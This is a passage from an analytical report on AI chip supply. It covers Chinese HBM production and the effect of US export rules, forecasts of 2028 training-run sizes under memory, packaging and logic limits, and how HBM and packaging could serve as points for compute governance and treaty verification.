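Estimates of how many HBM stacks China made in 2026 vary several-fold. AI Frontiers forecast about 7 million in February, enough for 600,000 chips with eight stacks each, while Epoch AI's figures imply roughly 1.5 million. The difference seems to come mainly from timing. Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT would devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. It assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only in December and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so most of the new wafers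 count towards 2027. Without these two assumptions, its 2026 estimate would be four times as high, close to AI Frontiers' figure. CXMT's delays support the lower estimate, which may still be too high.

XMC, a smaller company, also makes HBM. Epoch AI assumes that XMC produces a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of its output to Huawei.

### Chinese packaging

Packaging is one of the stronger parts of China's chip industry because foreign companies have for decades paid firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian to assemble chips. Patel and colleagues report that JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to drill vias and stack dies for CXMT. Western and Korean memory makers do this work themselves. US controls on one Chinese memory maker could therefore fail to cover much of the work that goes into its HBM.

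The packagers have also been buying foreign bonding machines that US rules don't control. According to Epoch AI, China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of hybrid bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Some of those machines are probably for stacking logic, which Huawei plans to do first in its phone chips and from 2030 in its Ascend chips.

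Huawei's weakness is its packaging yield. If 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, failures wasted about 24 million GB of HBM up to the end of 2025, enough for roughly 190,000 910Cs. Huawei couldn't buy more HBM to replace it, so each failed package reduced the number of chips it could make, rather than only raising its costs.

Packaging capacity could become a limit if HBM supply grows quickly. Huawei plans to quadruple chip performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028. Its logic process will barely improve over that period, so it will need more or larger dies in each package. Epoch AI assumes that memory remains the limit through 2028 and treats its forecasts as upper bounds in case packaging or logic runs out first.

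### How earlier forecasts did

| Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| CXMT would mass-produce HBM2 in 2026 | reportedly started in 2024 |
| Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 (a US official, June 2025) | about 800,000 |
| Fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026 (Patel and colleagues, September 2025) | about 1.5 million, of which 750,000 have HBM |
| About 2 million CXMT stacks in 2026, probably including HBM3E (the same) | about 1.5 million or fewer, with HBM3E only starting |
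| About 7 million Chinese stacks in 2026 (AI Frontiers, February 2026) | much too high |

The first row comes from Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. Most of the 2026 figures in the right-hand column are estimates, because neither Huawei nor CXMT publishes its production figures.

Patel and colleagues were right about the memory shortage but missed how Huawei would respond. They mentioned that Huawei could use slower memory but dismissed the option as unsuitable for large-scale use of leading models. Huawei found a use for slower memory by splitting the work between two chips. A forecast that assumes each chip needs a fixed amount of HBM will tend to overstate how much a memory shortage reduces the number of chips, though it may be accurate about the number that can generate text quickly.

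### How much of this was the HBM rule?

Several other restrictions affected Chinese AI chips in the same period.

The controls on logic mostly affect how powerful each chip is. Huawei cut the size of its logic dies from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950, and Epoch AI thinks it did so because SMIC struggles to make large dies without defects. The 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's roadmap showed its 2026 chip as less powerful than its best earlier one, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* noted, and more HBM would not have prevented that decline.

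Restrictions on Nvidia's chips probably deprived China of more memory in 2025 than the HBM rule did. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia was selling about 350,000 H20s a quarter in late 2024 and early 2025. At 96 GB each, those chips brought about 34 million GB of HBM into China every quarter, the same amount as 2.1 million of the stockpiled stacks. The licence requirement of April 2025 stopped those sales, while Huawei was still using its stockpile.

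Chinese policy, by contrast, has raised demand for Chinese chips. Patel and colleagues attribute Chinese buyers' apparent loss of interest in Nvidia's H20 to government pressure on the big technology companies. They predicted that Beijing would drop this policy once Huawei ran out of HBM. Nvidia still assumed it would make no data centre sales to China in late 2026, so either the prediction was wrong or the remaining obstacles are on the American side. Beijing has also given CXMT funding, including $2 billion from a state chip fund.

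The remaining effect of the HBM rule is the lack of growth in China's output of HBM-equipped chips in 2026. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs that year with unlimited memory. That overstates what the rule prevented, because those chips would need 640 million GB of HBM, about 15% of the 2026 world demand implied by SemiAnalysis's figures. Suppliers had already sold out, so Chinese buyers would have had to outbid Nvidia for it.

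A more realistic guess is that without the rule, Huawei would have made 1.5 to 3 million Ascends with HBM in 2026, which would have taken 6–11% of the world's HBM supply after packaging losses. It made about 750,000, so the rule probably cut its output of these chips by half to three quarters in 2026, after having little effect in 2025.

### Time bought or substitution sped up

Supporters of the controls argue that the rule bought time. Patel and colleagues and the Council on Foreign Relations conclude that export controls are holding Huawei back. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* calls HBM the key bottleneck for advanced AI chips in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure would stay around 1% through 2028 if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM.

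There is now some evidence for the opposing view, that the rule made Chinese companies replace foreign memory sooner. Chinese chip designers are preparing to buy CXMT's HBM3E although it is slower and more expensive than SK Hynix's, and few would do so if they could buy from Korea. Software may follow a similar path. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them, and each new user exposes faults that Huawei can fix. Progress is uneven, though. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from the company's engineers, failed to complete a run, and went back to Nvidia.

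Chinese firms were already working to replace foreign HBM before the rule. Well before December 2024, Potkin and Baptista reported in *Chinese firms make headway in producing high bandwidth memory for AI chipsets* that CXMT had developed sample HBM chips with Tongfu. CXMT also began work on HBM3E as early as 2024. Its HBM2 arrived ahead of schedule before the rule, and its HBM3 fell behind schedule after it. If the rule sped up CXMT's technical progress, the difficulty of making newer generations outweighed that effect. The accompanying equipment controls were meant to increase that difficulty.

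The HBM rules' effect on investment may show up later. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that, on that path, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's domestic supply will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from about 3-fold to 9-fold, so the weakness of Huawei's chips would matter almost as much as the shortage of memory.

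CXMT has stockpiled enough machines to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, according to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers, but will then struggle to expand and to develop newer generations. BIS was considering adding the company to the Entity List in May 2025 but appears to have shelved the idea during trade talks. If CXMT can keep buying Japanese and Dutch machines, the rule will probably hold back Huawei's output of HBM-equipped chips for two or three years from 2026; otherwise, the shortage could last into the 2030s.

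## What supply forecasts imply for the size of training runs

Forecasts of HBM, wafers and packaging show how many AI chips the world can make in a year. The size of the largest training run also depends on how many older chips are still running, how many of them one developer controls, and how that developer uses them:

operations in a run = installed chips × developer's share × share of those used for the run × peak speed × efficiency × length of the run

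If the chips are counted in H100-equivalents, the peak speed is 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second for each.

Figures for 2025 allow a rough test of the formula. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, which suggests about 820,000 in the middle of 2025. If OpenAI had used a quarter of those for six months on one run, at 20% of their peak speed, the run would have taken about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest run of publicly known size, xAI's Grok 4 from the same year, took about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI. The match is partly luck, but the assumptions seem roughly right.

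### Three cases for 2028

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). They therefore sold about 13 million in 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which suggests sales of about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

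Nvidia forecasts that its revenue will grow 75% in 2027, and Epoch AI estimates that AI chips deliver about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. Together these imply sales of about 75 million in 2027 and a total of 128 million by the end of that year. The total is probably a little high, because Nvidia is raising its prices and some old chips will have stopped running.

The 2028 cases treat every new AI chip as a Rubin with 288 GB of HBM, equivalent to six H100s. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that ratio. The supply figures extend estimates from earlier sections.

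| Case | Supply in 2028 | Assumptions | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic binds | 2 million N3 wafers for AI | N3 output is 50% above its late-2025 rate; AI takes 86%, the share Chiam and colleagues expect in 2027; 10 chips per wafer | 20 million |
| Packaging binds | 2.8 million CoWoS wafers | TSMC averages 235,000 a month; 80% go to AI chips; 12 packages per wafer; 95% work | 26 million |
| Memory binds | 9 billion GB of HBM | supply is a little over twice the 4.3 billion GB that SemiAnalysis's figures imply for 2026; 95% of packages work | 30 million |

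The least certain number is 10 chips per N3 wafer, which lies between the six or seven Rubins that Chiam and colleagues' figures imply and the 20 or so B300s from an N5 wafer. The logic case gives only 12 million chips at six per wafer, but 40 million at 20, and logic is then no longer the limit. The cases also leave out AI chips on TSMC's 2 nm process and packages from other companies. Including these would raise the first two figures.

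The next table shows the result of each case for a run in the second half of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that chips are first used about three months after they are sold, so the installed total includes only chips sold by the end of June.

| | Logic binds | Packaging binds | Memory binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2028 (million H100-equivalents) | 120 | 154 | 178 |
| Installed during the run (million) | 188 | 205 | 217 |
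| One developer's 20% (million) | 38 | 41 | 43 |
| A quarter of those, for one run (million) | 9.4 | 10.3 | 10.9 |
| Operations in six months, at 20% efficiency | 2.9 × 10²⁸ | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 3.3 × 10²⁸ |

Output in 2028 is 48% higher in the memory case than in the logic case, but the largest run is only 15% larger. Most of the chips in the run were made in earlier years, so a one-year shortfall in one input has a limited effect.

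The assumptions about the developer matter far more. If the developer had 10% of the world's chips, used a tenth of them for the run and reached 10% efficiency, the run would be a tenth as large as estimated. If it had 30% of the chips, used half of them and reached 35% efficiency, the run would be about five times as large as estimated.

A training run of 3 × 10²⁸ operations in late 2028 would be about 60 times the size of Grok 4's, which implies growth of about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that rate continued, the largest run in late 2028 would be about three times as large.

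### Why a shortage reaches the largest run last

In all three cases, the largest run uses 5% of the world's AI chips. A developer that wants a bigger run during a shortage can take chips from someone else.

If 2028 output in the memory case were half as large, the number of installed chips would fall by a fifth, from 217 million to 173 million. The developer would have to raise its share from 20% to 25% to keep its 43 million chips, which would leave less for smaller AI companies, universities and ordinary cloud customers.

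This already seems to be happening. By May 2026, GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second data centre. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Patel described AI labs paying as much as $2.40 an hour for H100s on two- to three-year contracts. Running an H100 for five years costs about $1.40 an hour. Also in March, Chiam and colleagues wrote that they had asked every small cloud company they knew for a modest cluster and found everything taken.

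Epoch AI has estimated how long OpenAI and Anthropic can keep increasing their compute faster than the world's total grows. Together they used about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% by around the end of 2030.

A developer can't keep growing faster than the total chip supply for as long if other leading developers expand at the same rate. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation at the end of 2025. If their combined share grew by a third each year, they would be using every AI chip in the world by spring 2029. If chips take two quarters to install instead of one, only 12 million were in operation at the end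 of 2025, and the five would reach that point by spring 2028. Other companies also need chips, so supply would limit the five before either date.

A developer can also make a training run larger by running its chips for longer, but that option is running out too. Frontier runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that they will reach about nine months around 2027. Extending a run beyond nine months probably isn't worth it. Lengthening the 2028 run from six months to nine would give a one-time increase of 50% in its size.

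Developers have more room to enlarge a training run by giving it a larger share of their own chips. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. A developer could double the size of a run by taking chips from either customers or experiments, but it would lose revenue or have fewer new ideas for the next model.

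Once the leading developers have used up these options, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Progress would continue even at constant spending, which adds chips every year, and the chips keep improving.

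A shortage in 2026 or 2027 would therefore probably have little effect on the size of the largest training run, while the same shortage in 2029 would reduce it almost proportionally. New memory and N3 factories will have increased supply by then, but developers will have less room to make up for any shortfall.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each of four possible limits would allow by 2030.

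| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1–5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power from sites across the US (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the time data takes to pass through a model's layers one after another. Larger batches spread this delay over more text, but only up to a point. Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would run short first, followed by chips.

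That conclusion still looks reasonable. Starting from 3 × 10²⁸ in late 2028, a developer would need to increase training compute about 2.5-fold a year to get there by late 2030.

The assumptions about chips have held up less evenly. The 2024 study relied on TSMC's plan to expand packaging by 60% a year, which would have taken CoWoS from about 34,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 87,000 at the end of 2026. Estimates for that date now run from 90,000 to 140,000. The study also assumed that data centre GPUs would use about 20% of leading-edge wafers through 2030. Chiam and colleagues' estimates imply that AI's N3 wafers alone would have been about 20% of all 3 and 5 nm output in 2026, before counting the many Blackwell chips still made on N5. Epoch AI mentioned that AI chips might come to dominate TSMC's newest processes but left this out of its main projection.

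In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. Each year, chips would become 1.35 times as efficient, and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Dean expected packaging and HBM to determine the growth in chip production. Raw capacity for each would double every year, but larger packages and taller stacks would offset some of the gain.

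| Dean's forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | about 20 million sold |
| 40 million by the end of 2026 | about 53 million, if sales grew 2.5-fold |
| packaging capacity doubles each year before adjustments | CoWoS grew about 1.9-fold in 2025 |
| logic wafers "very unlikely" to limit output before 2028 | N3 wafers short in 2026 |
| $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026 | close to $1 trillion a year |

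Dean's forecast underestimated the total and was too optimistic about wafer supply. Dean calculated that even if chip production doubled every year, AI would need no more than about 40% of TSMC's combined N5 and N3 capacity by 2027. The combined figure did not show the shortage of N3 wafers that began in 2026, when most designers moved to that process. Dean expected wafers to slow the growth of production after 2027, so the error about wafers was mainly in the timing.

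Dean's forecasts of training runs are harder to check because developers rarely publish the size of their runs. They include a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations between July 2025 and February 2026, about eight times the size of Grok 4's. A run that large could have happened without outsiders knowing. However, Dean assumed that the leading company uses 40% of its compute for training runs, which looks high compared with the share OpenAI reportedly uses.

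Forecasts made in 2026 agree that supply will stay tight in 2027 but say less about later years. Omdia's *AI Demand Drives 94.1% Surge in Semiconductor Forecast for 2026* expects shortages of HBM, advanced packaging and logic capacity until at least 2027. TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* (2026) says the DRAM deficit will be hard to resolve in 2027 because equipment takes so long to arrive. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends the projections to 2031 but draws heavily on Dean's work, so it does not independently support that work.

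Patel expects the limit to move again by 2030, to the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), 2ooks' notes on the interview, reports that making a gigawatt's worth of AI chips a year takes about 3.5 of these machines, and that ASML builds about 70 a year, rising to about 100 by 2030. Dean estimates that each Rubin needs 3.3 kW, including its share of the data centre, so the 20 million chips of the logic case would need 66 GW. Making them in one year would occupy about 230 machines, more than three years of ASML's current output. Chipmakers already own many machines, but they also use them to make phone chips and ordinary memory.

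Forecasters have mostly been too cautious about memory revenue. According to Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough*, a public model from 2024 predicted $214 billion of memory sales for all of 2026. SK Hynix alone took in $78 billion in the third quarter. The extra revenue is a poor guide to how many stacks factories can make, because much of it came from higher prices.

The longest-range estimate hardly constrains training runs this decade. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt argue in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people will probably keep the world's cumulative AI computing below 10³⁶ operations by 2034. That limit is more than 100,000 times what 200 million H100-equivalents could do in a year at full speed.

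### Power, buildings and money

More chips are useful only if someone can house, power and pay for them. The three cases for 2028 would need far more data center space, electricity and money than the industry has provided so far.

| Case for 2028 | New chips | Power needed | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic binds | 20 million | 66 GW | $2.2 trillion |
| Packaging binds | 26 million | 85 GW | $2.8 trillion |
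| Memory binds | 30 million | 98 GW | $3.2 trillion |

The power column uses 3.3 kW per Rubin. The capital column starts from 2026 spending of nearly $1 trillion on about 33 million H100-equivalents, or $30,000 each, and a 30% yearly improvement in compute per dollar lowers that to about $18,000 by 2028. This probably overstates the cost, because some of the 2026 spending pays for later years. For example, Patel says Google is already putting down deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029.

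The chips sold in 2026 need roughly 27 GW. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that a Blackwell GPU, which counts as 2.53 H100s, needs 2.09 kW, or about 0.83 kW per H100-equivalent. Patel's estimate that the United States would add about 20 GW in 2026 is consistent with this. Even in the logic case, the world would therefore have to add about two and a half times as much power in 2028 as in 2026.

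Power has been easier to get than Epoch AI expected in 2024, when its central estimate was 30 GW for all American AI data centres by 2030. The country may have added two thirds of that in 2026 alone. Patel argues that power will not hold back the United States, since companies can buy many kinds of generators from many suppliers. Construction is a more immediate problem, and Patel named data centre delays at Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A delay of a few months leaves finished chips idle but doesn't reduce the number that factories make, so it slows growth in the installed stock but isn't reflected in forecasts of chip supply.

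Besides chips, money is the more serious possible limit in 2028. Nvidia expects the five largest cloud companies to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027, and the logic case would require $2.2 trillion in 2028. Epoch AI notes that capital spending already takes most of the operating profits of the companies leading the buildout. They would have to borrow much more, earn much more from AI, or slow the buildout.

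The autumn fall in AI-related shares does not stop Google and Microsoft from building data centres, because they can pay for many of them with income from other businesses. It matters more to OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller cloud companies, which rely on investors and lenders. By Patel's account, cloud companies refused to sign contracts with OpenAI for about four months because they did not think it could pay. They changed their minds after it raised $110 billion. Financing can therefore become the limit on compute, or stop being the limit, within months.

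There was no sign by early December that the fall in share prices had reduced chip orders. On 1 December Nvidia repeated its forecast of 75% growth, and EconoTimes reported that Nvidia's data centre leases and agreements with cloud providers came to $102 billion, on top of its commitments to suppliers. But if the cloud agreements are mostly to rent computing power, Nvidia is paying for some of the demand for its own chips, so its order book is a weaker sign of what customers can afford.

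Cost could also limit the size of a run. Ten million H100-equivalents in 2028 would draw roughly 6 GW, and renting a gigawatt costs $10–13 billion a year, according to the interview with Patel. Six months would cost $30–39 billion, most of what OpenAI planned to spend on all its computing in 2026. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, predicts that AI companies will only have the money for training systems of 2 GW in 2028 and 5 GW between 2029 and 2031. With the same run length and efficiency, 2 GW would give about 10²⁸ operations, a third of the figure in the three cases.

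Chips will probably still be the main limit on the world's AI compute in 2027. In 2028, chips and money are about equally likely to run short first. If money runs short first, the largest training run will be smaller than in any of the three cases, and a shortage of memory or wafers will be at most a minor cause.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

All these forecasts measure compute in H100-equivalents, a unit that works well only if memory grows along with arithmetic speed. The table compares several Nvidia chips with the H100 on arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity.

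| Chip | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H200 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Rubin | 6 | 5.7 | 3.6 |

If a fleet of H200s and a fleet of Rubins each totaled 10 million H100-equivalents, the H200 fleet would have 50% more memory bandwidth and almost three times the memory. It would be about as good for pretraining and clearly better for generation, which takes up most of reinforcement learning, but it would use more power and space.

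How much compute a memory forecast implies also depends on the type of chip. In the memory case, the 2028 supply of HBM is enough for 30 million chips with 288 GB each. They count as 178 million H100-equivalents if they are Rubins, but would count as only 75 million if they were B300s.

Total memory bandwidth has kept up with arithmetic so far. The AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB per second, and Epoch AI finds that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year, with a range of 4.0 to 4.5. In *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Emberson puts the growth in arithmetic at 3.3-fold a year. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the bandwidth figure is for a running total that started near zero in 2022, while the arithmetic figure is for sales in each quarter.

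A better test is to divide total memory bandwidth by total compute. If both totals run to the end of 2025, 70 million TB a second shared among 20 million H100-equivalents is 3.5 TB a second each, close to an H100's 3.35. A Rubin has 3.2 TB a second per H100-equivalent. Memory capacity per H100-equivalent is falling much faster, from 114 GB in a B300 to 48 GB in a Rubin.

When memory is short, designers can economize further by putting less of it on each chip. If the 2028 chips had 192 GB each, as in one reported version of Rubin Ultra, the memory supply would be enough for about 45 million of them. That is more than the logic or packaging cases allow, so memory would no longer limit the number of chips. The year's total in H100-equivalents would not reflect the one-third reduction in memory per chip, just as Nvidia's October cut to Rubin's bandwidth left Rubin's rating unchanged.

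Dean dealt with this by measuring text generation in a second unit, the "H100-bandwidth-equivalent", which counts 3.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth as one chip. Few other forecasts do the same.

In the formula for a training run, less memory per chip is counted as lower efficiency. If it cut the 2028 run's efficiency from 20% to 15%, the memory case would fall from 3.3 × 10²⁸ operations to 2.5 × 10²⁸. That loss is larger than the difference between the memory and logic cases, and it would not appear in a count of chips.

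## Memory and packaging as points of control in compute governance

Governments can also limit the supply of AI chips on purpose. Compute governance uses that supply to see who is developing AI, to influence who gets computing power, or to stop projects that break the rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of the idea. Chips can't be copied the way data and algorithms can, so a seller can withhold them. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of power. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, and a few companies dominate several steps of production.

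The paper's summary gives chip design, extreme ultraviolet lithography and fabrication as examples of those steps, but not memory or packaging. Later work often omits them too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) bases the monitoring of chip supply on the fewer than 20 fabs needed for AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relies on a similar count of fabs, and compares a register of chips, from fabrication to destruction, with the accounting of nuclear material.

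### Five tests for the three inputs

The table rates each input as a point of control, mostly using estimates from earlier sections. The ratings in words are rough judgements.

| Test | HBM | Advanced packaging | Advanced logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | three companies make nearly all of it | TSMC dominates; ASE, Amkor and Intel are expanding | TSMC has about 90% |
| Share going to AI | 97% in late 2025 | 84% in late 2025 | about 10% in 2025; just under 60% of N3 in 2026 |
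| Ease of counting | good | fair | fair |
| Time to build a substitute | several years | one to two years | three to five years, longer without the best lithography machines |
| Harm to others from a limit | small or large, depending on what is limited | fairly small | large |

HBM is the easiest input to count because the memory maker sells finished stacks to another company, and an inspector can compare the two companies' records. TSMC makes most logic dies and packages them itself, so an inspector would have only TSMC's records. The number of logic wafers is also only a rough guide to the number of chips, because the share of dies that work varies widely.

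Packaging is easier to replace than logic or HBM because it uses older tools and Chinese companies already have long experience with it. Logic is the hardest to replace, but it has the most users outside AI. However, ChinaTalk's *Export Controls and HBM* points out that all three use etching and lithography machines, so a control aimed at one can slow a rival's progress in the others.

How HBM controls affect other users depends on what a government limits. Hardly anyone outside AI buys finished stacks, so a cap on them would not reduce phone makers' memory supply. It would help phone makers, because suppliers could use the freed wafers for ordinary DRAM. HBM uses an estimated 22–28% of DRAM wafers in 2026. If a cap halved HBM output and suppliers switched the freed wafers, ordinary DRAM output would rise by 14–19%.

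A cap on memory factories, by contrast, would hurt phone and PC makers, because AI companies would outbid them for much of the remaining memory. Those industries are already suffering from the memory shortage. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) cites forecasts that the shortage would shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026.

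HBM and ordinary DRAM draw on the same wafer supply, which also makes cheating easier. A supplier could quietly move ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, so inspectors would have to monitor factories that officially make no HBM, or at least the machines that etch vias and stack dies.

### Restricting exports

To restrict HBM exports, a government has to define HBM, apply its rules to sellers in other countries, and decide who may buy. The United States has done all three since December 2024. In July 2024, *U.S. weighs new restrictions on China's access to AI memory chips* (2024) reported that it was unclear what authority Washington could use over Samsung and SK Hynix. BIS later resolved this by using the foreign direct product rule.

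CNAS wants to change the third step to a whitelist, under which suppliers could sell HBM only to approved chip designers. The current rule depends on where a buyer and its parent company are based, so a front company in a third country might get some HBM. A whitelist would require little paperwork, since buyers other than the four big American designers took only about $340 million of HBM in the last quarter of 2025. But a new chip company would need government approval before it could buy memory, which would favour the established designers.

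A whitelist would not stop people from smuggling finished chips. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require exporters to verify where their AI chips are and to report suspected diversion. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the legislation, says the bill forbids kill switches and backdoors. Location checks work on chips that are installed and connected. They can't track HBM before it is packaged, because a loose stack can't report its location.

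In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed limiting China's total computing power to 10% of the American level. The proposal would set the permitted performance of each exported chip partly by memory bandwidth. Estimates in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, suggest that the 10% limit would be hard to meet. If Washington takes a transactional approach to China, American compute will peak at seven times the compute available to Chinese companies in 2027, which puts China at about 14% of the American level. Strict enforcement against smuggling and overseas rental, together with an end to H200 sales, would raise the ratio to 12 and put China at about 8%.

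Component counts can also be used to check compliance with the rule that H200 exports must not take capacity from American customers, a use Epoch AI lists for its data. One million H200s would need about 148 million GB of HBM, allowing for packaging losses. That is 3.4% of the world's 2026 supply and enough for 490,000 Rubins with 288 GB each. The Rubins would provide almost three times as much compute as the H200s, measured by arithmetic speed.

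But that is the most American customers could lose. Rubins need N3 wafers, which H200s do not, and suppliers would have to switch from making HBM3E for H200s to making HBM4 for Rubins. If N3 wafers are the only limit, cancelling H200s would save memory but would not allow more Rubins to be made. CNAS doubts that any exporter could credibly certify that its sales take no supply from American customers. It cites reports that Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from H200s to Rubins in March 2026, when sales to China stalled, which suggests that the two products compete to some extent.

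### Checking declared chip output

An inspector can check a company's declared AI chip output against deliveries of HBM and packaging. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes two registers that would help, one of critical chipmaking tools and components and one of the chips that factories produce.

Suppose a company declares one million chips like the B300, each with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. A CoWoS wafer holds 16 packages, and 95% of packages and 70% of logic dies work. The delivery figures are invented.

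| Input | Amount the declaration implies | Amount delivered | Chips the delivery would make |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | 8.4 million | 10.1 million | 1.2 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 66,000 | 79,000 | 1.2 million |
| Logic wafers | 50,000 | 60,000 | 1.2 million |

The gap is 200,000 chips, or 500,000 H100-equivalents. The company might say that the extra stacks are in storage, but that wouldn't explain the packaging wafers used. It might instead say that more packages failed than expected. Yield would have to be 79% to account for the gap, and the inspector could ask to see about 260,000 scrapped packages.

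An inspector could not expose the company from logic records alone. If the inspector knew only that between 50% and 85% of dies work, 60,000 wafers could have yielded from 0.86 to 1.45 million chips, and the declared one million falls within that range.

Small gaps are harder to find. If the inspector knows only that the packaging yield is between 95% and 99%, a company could declare one million chips and make 40,000 more undetected. Those extra chips would have the computing power of about 100,000 H100s. Running for six months at 20% of peak speed, they could do 3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than half the number used to train Grok 4.

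That gap would be far too large for a strict treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could narrow the gap by also counting failed packages, but the 1% tolerance that BIS already applies to exports of slower HBM would still let a company hide roughly 10,000 chips. Detecting smaller numbers would probably require a serial number on every stack and chip.

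The inspector also has to know how many HBM stacks each chip uses. Eight million stacks could go into one million chips with eight stacks each or two million with four, so someone would have to open a sample of finished packages. The memory records would not cover chips without HBM, such as Huawei's 950PR.

Public estimates are too imprecise for inspectors to rely on. Estimates of Google's use of CoWoS wafers, for example, differ by about a quarter. Inspectors would need the companies' own records.

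### Limiting new capacity

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give memory a larger role than most proposals do. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents the development of superintelligence until it is safe. Their draft treaty would require tracking AI chips from the start of production, and it lists HBM, logic, testing, packaging and assembly among the steps to monitor. Factories that inspectors cannot track would have to stop making AI chips. A council of member states could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, leaving enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. Members could usually sell each other chips, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consensus, because a factory can keep supplying a country for many years after it quits the treaty.

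*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, including this draft. Six track chip production and only two cap it. None of the policy categories it compares is specific to memory or packaging, but Koopmanschap and Barten argue that halting production is feasible, partly because so few companies make HBM or package AI chips.

A freeze on capacity would be simpler than an annual quota. The table shows the estimated result in 2028 if each input were held at about its present level, using the same assumptions as the earlier 2028 cases.

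| Frozen input | Supply in 2028 | Rubins this allows | Without a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, at 2026 output | 4.3 billion GB | 14 million | 30 million |
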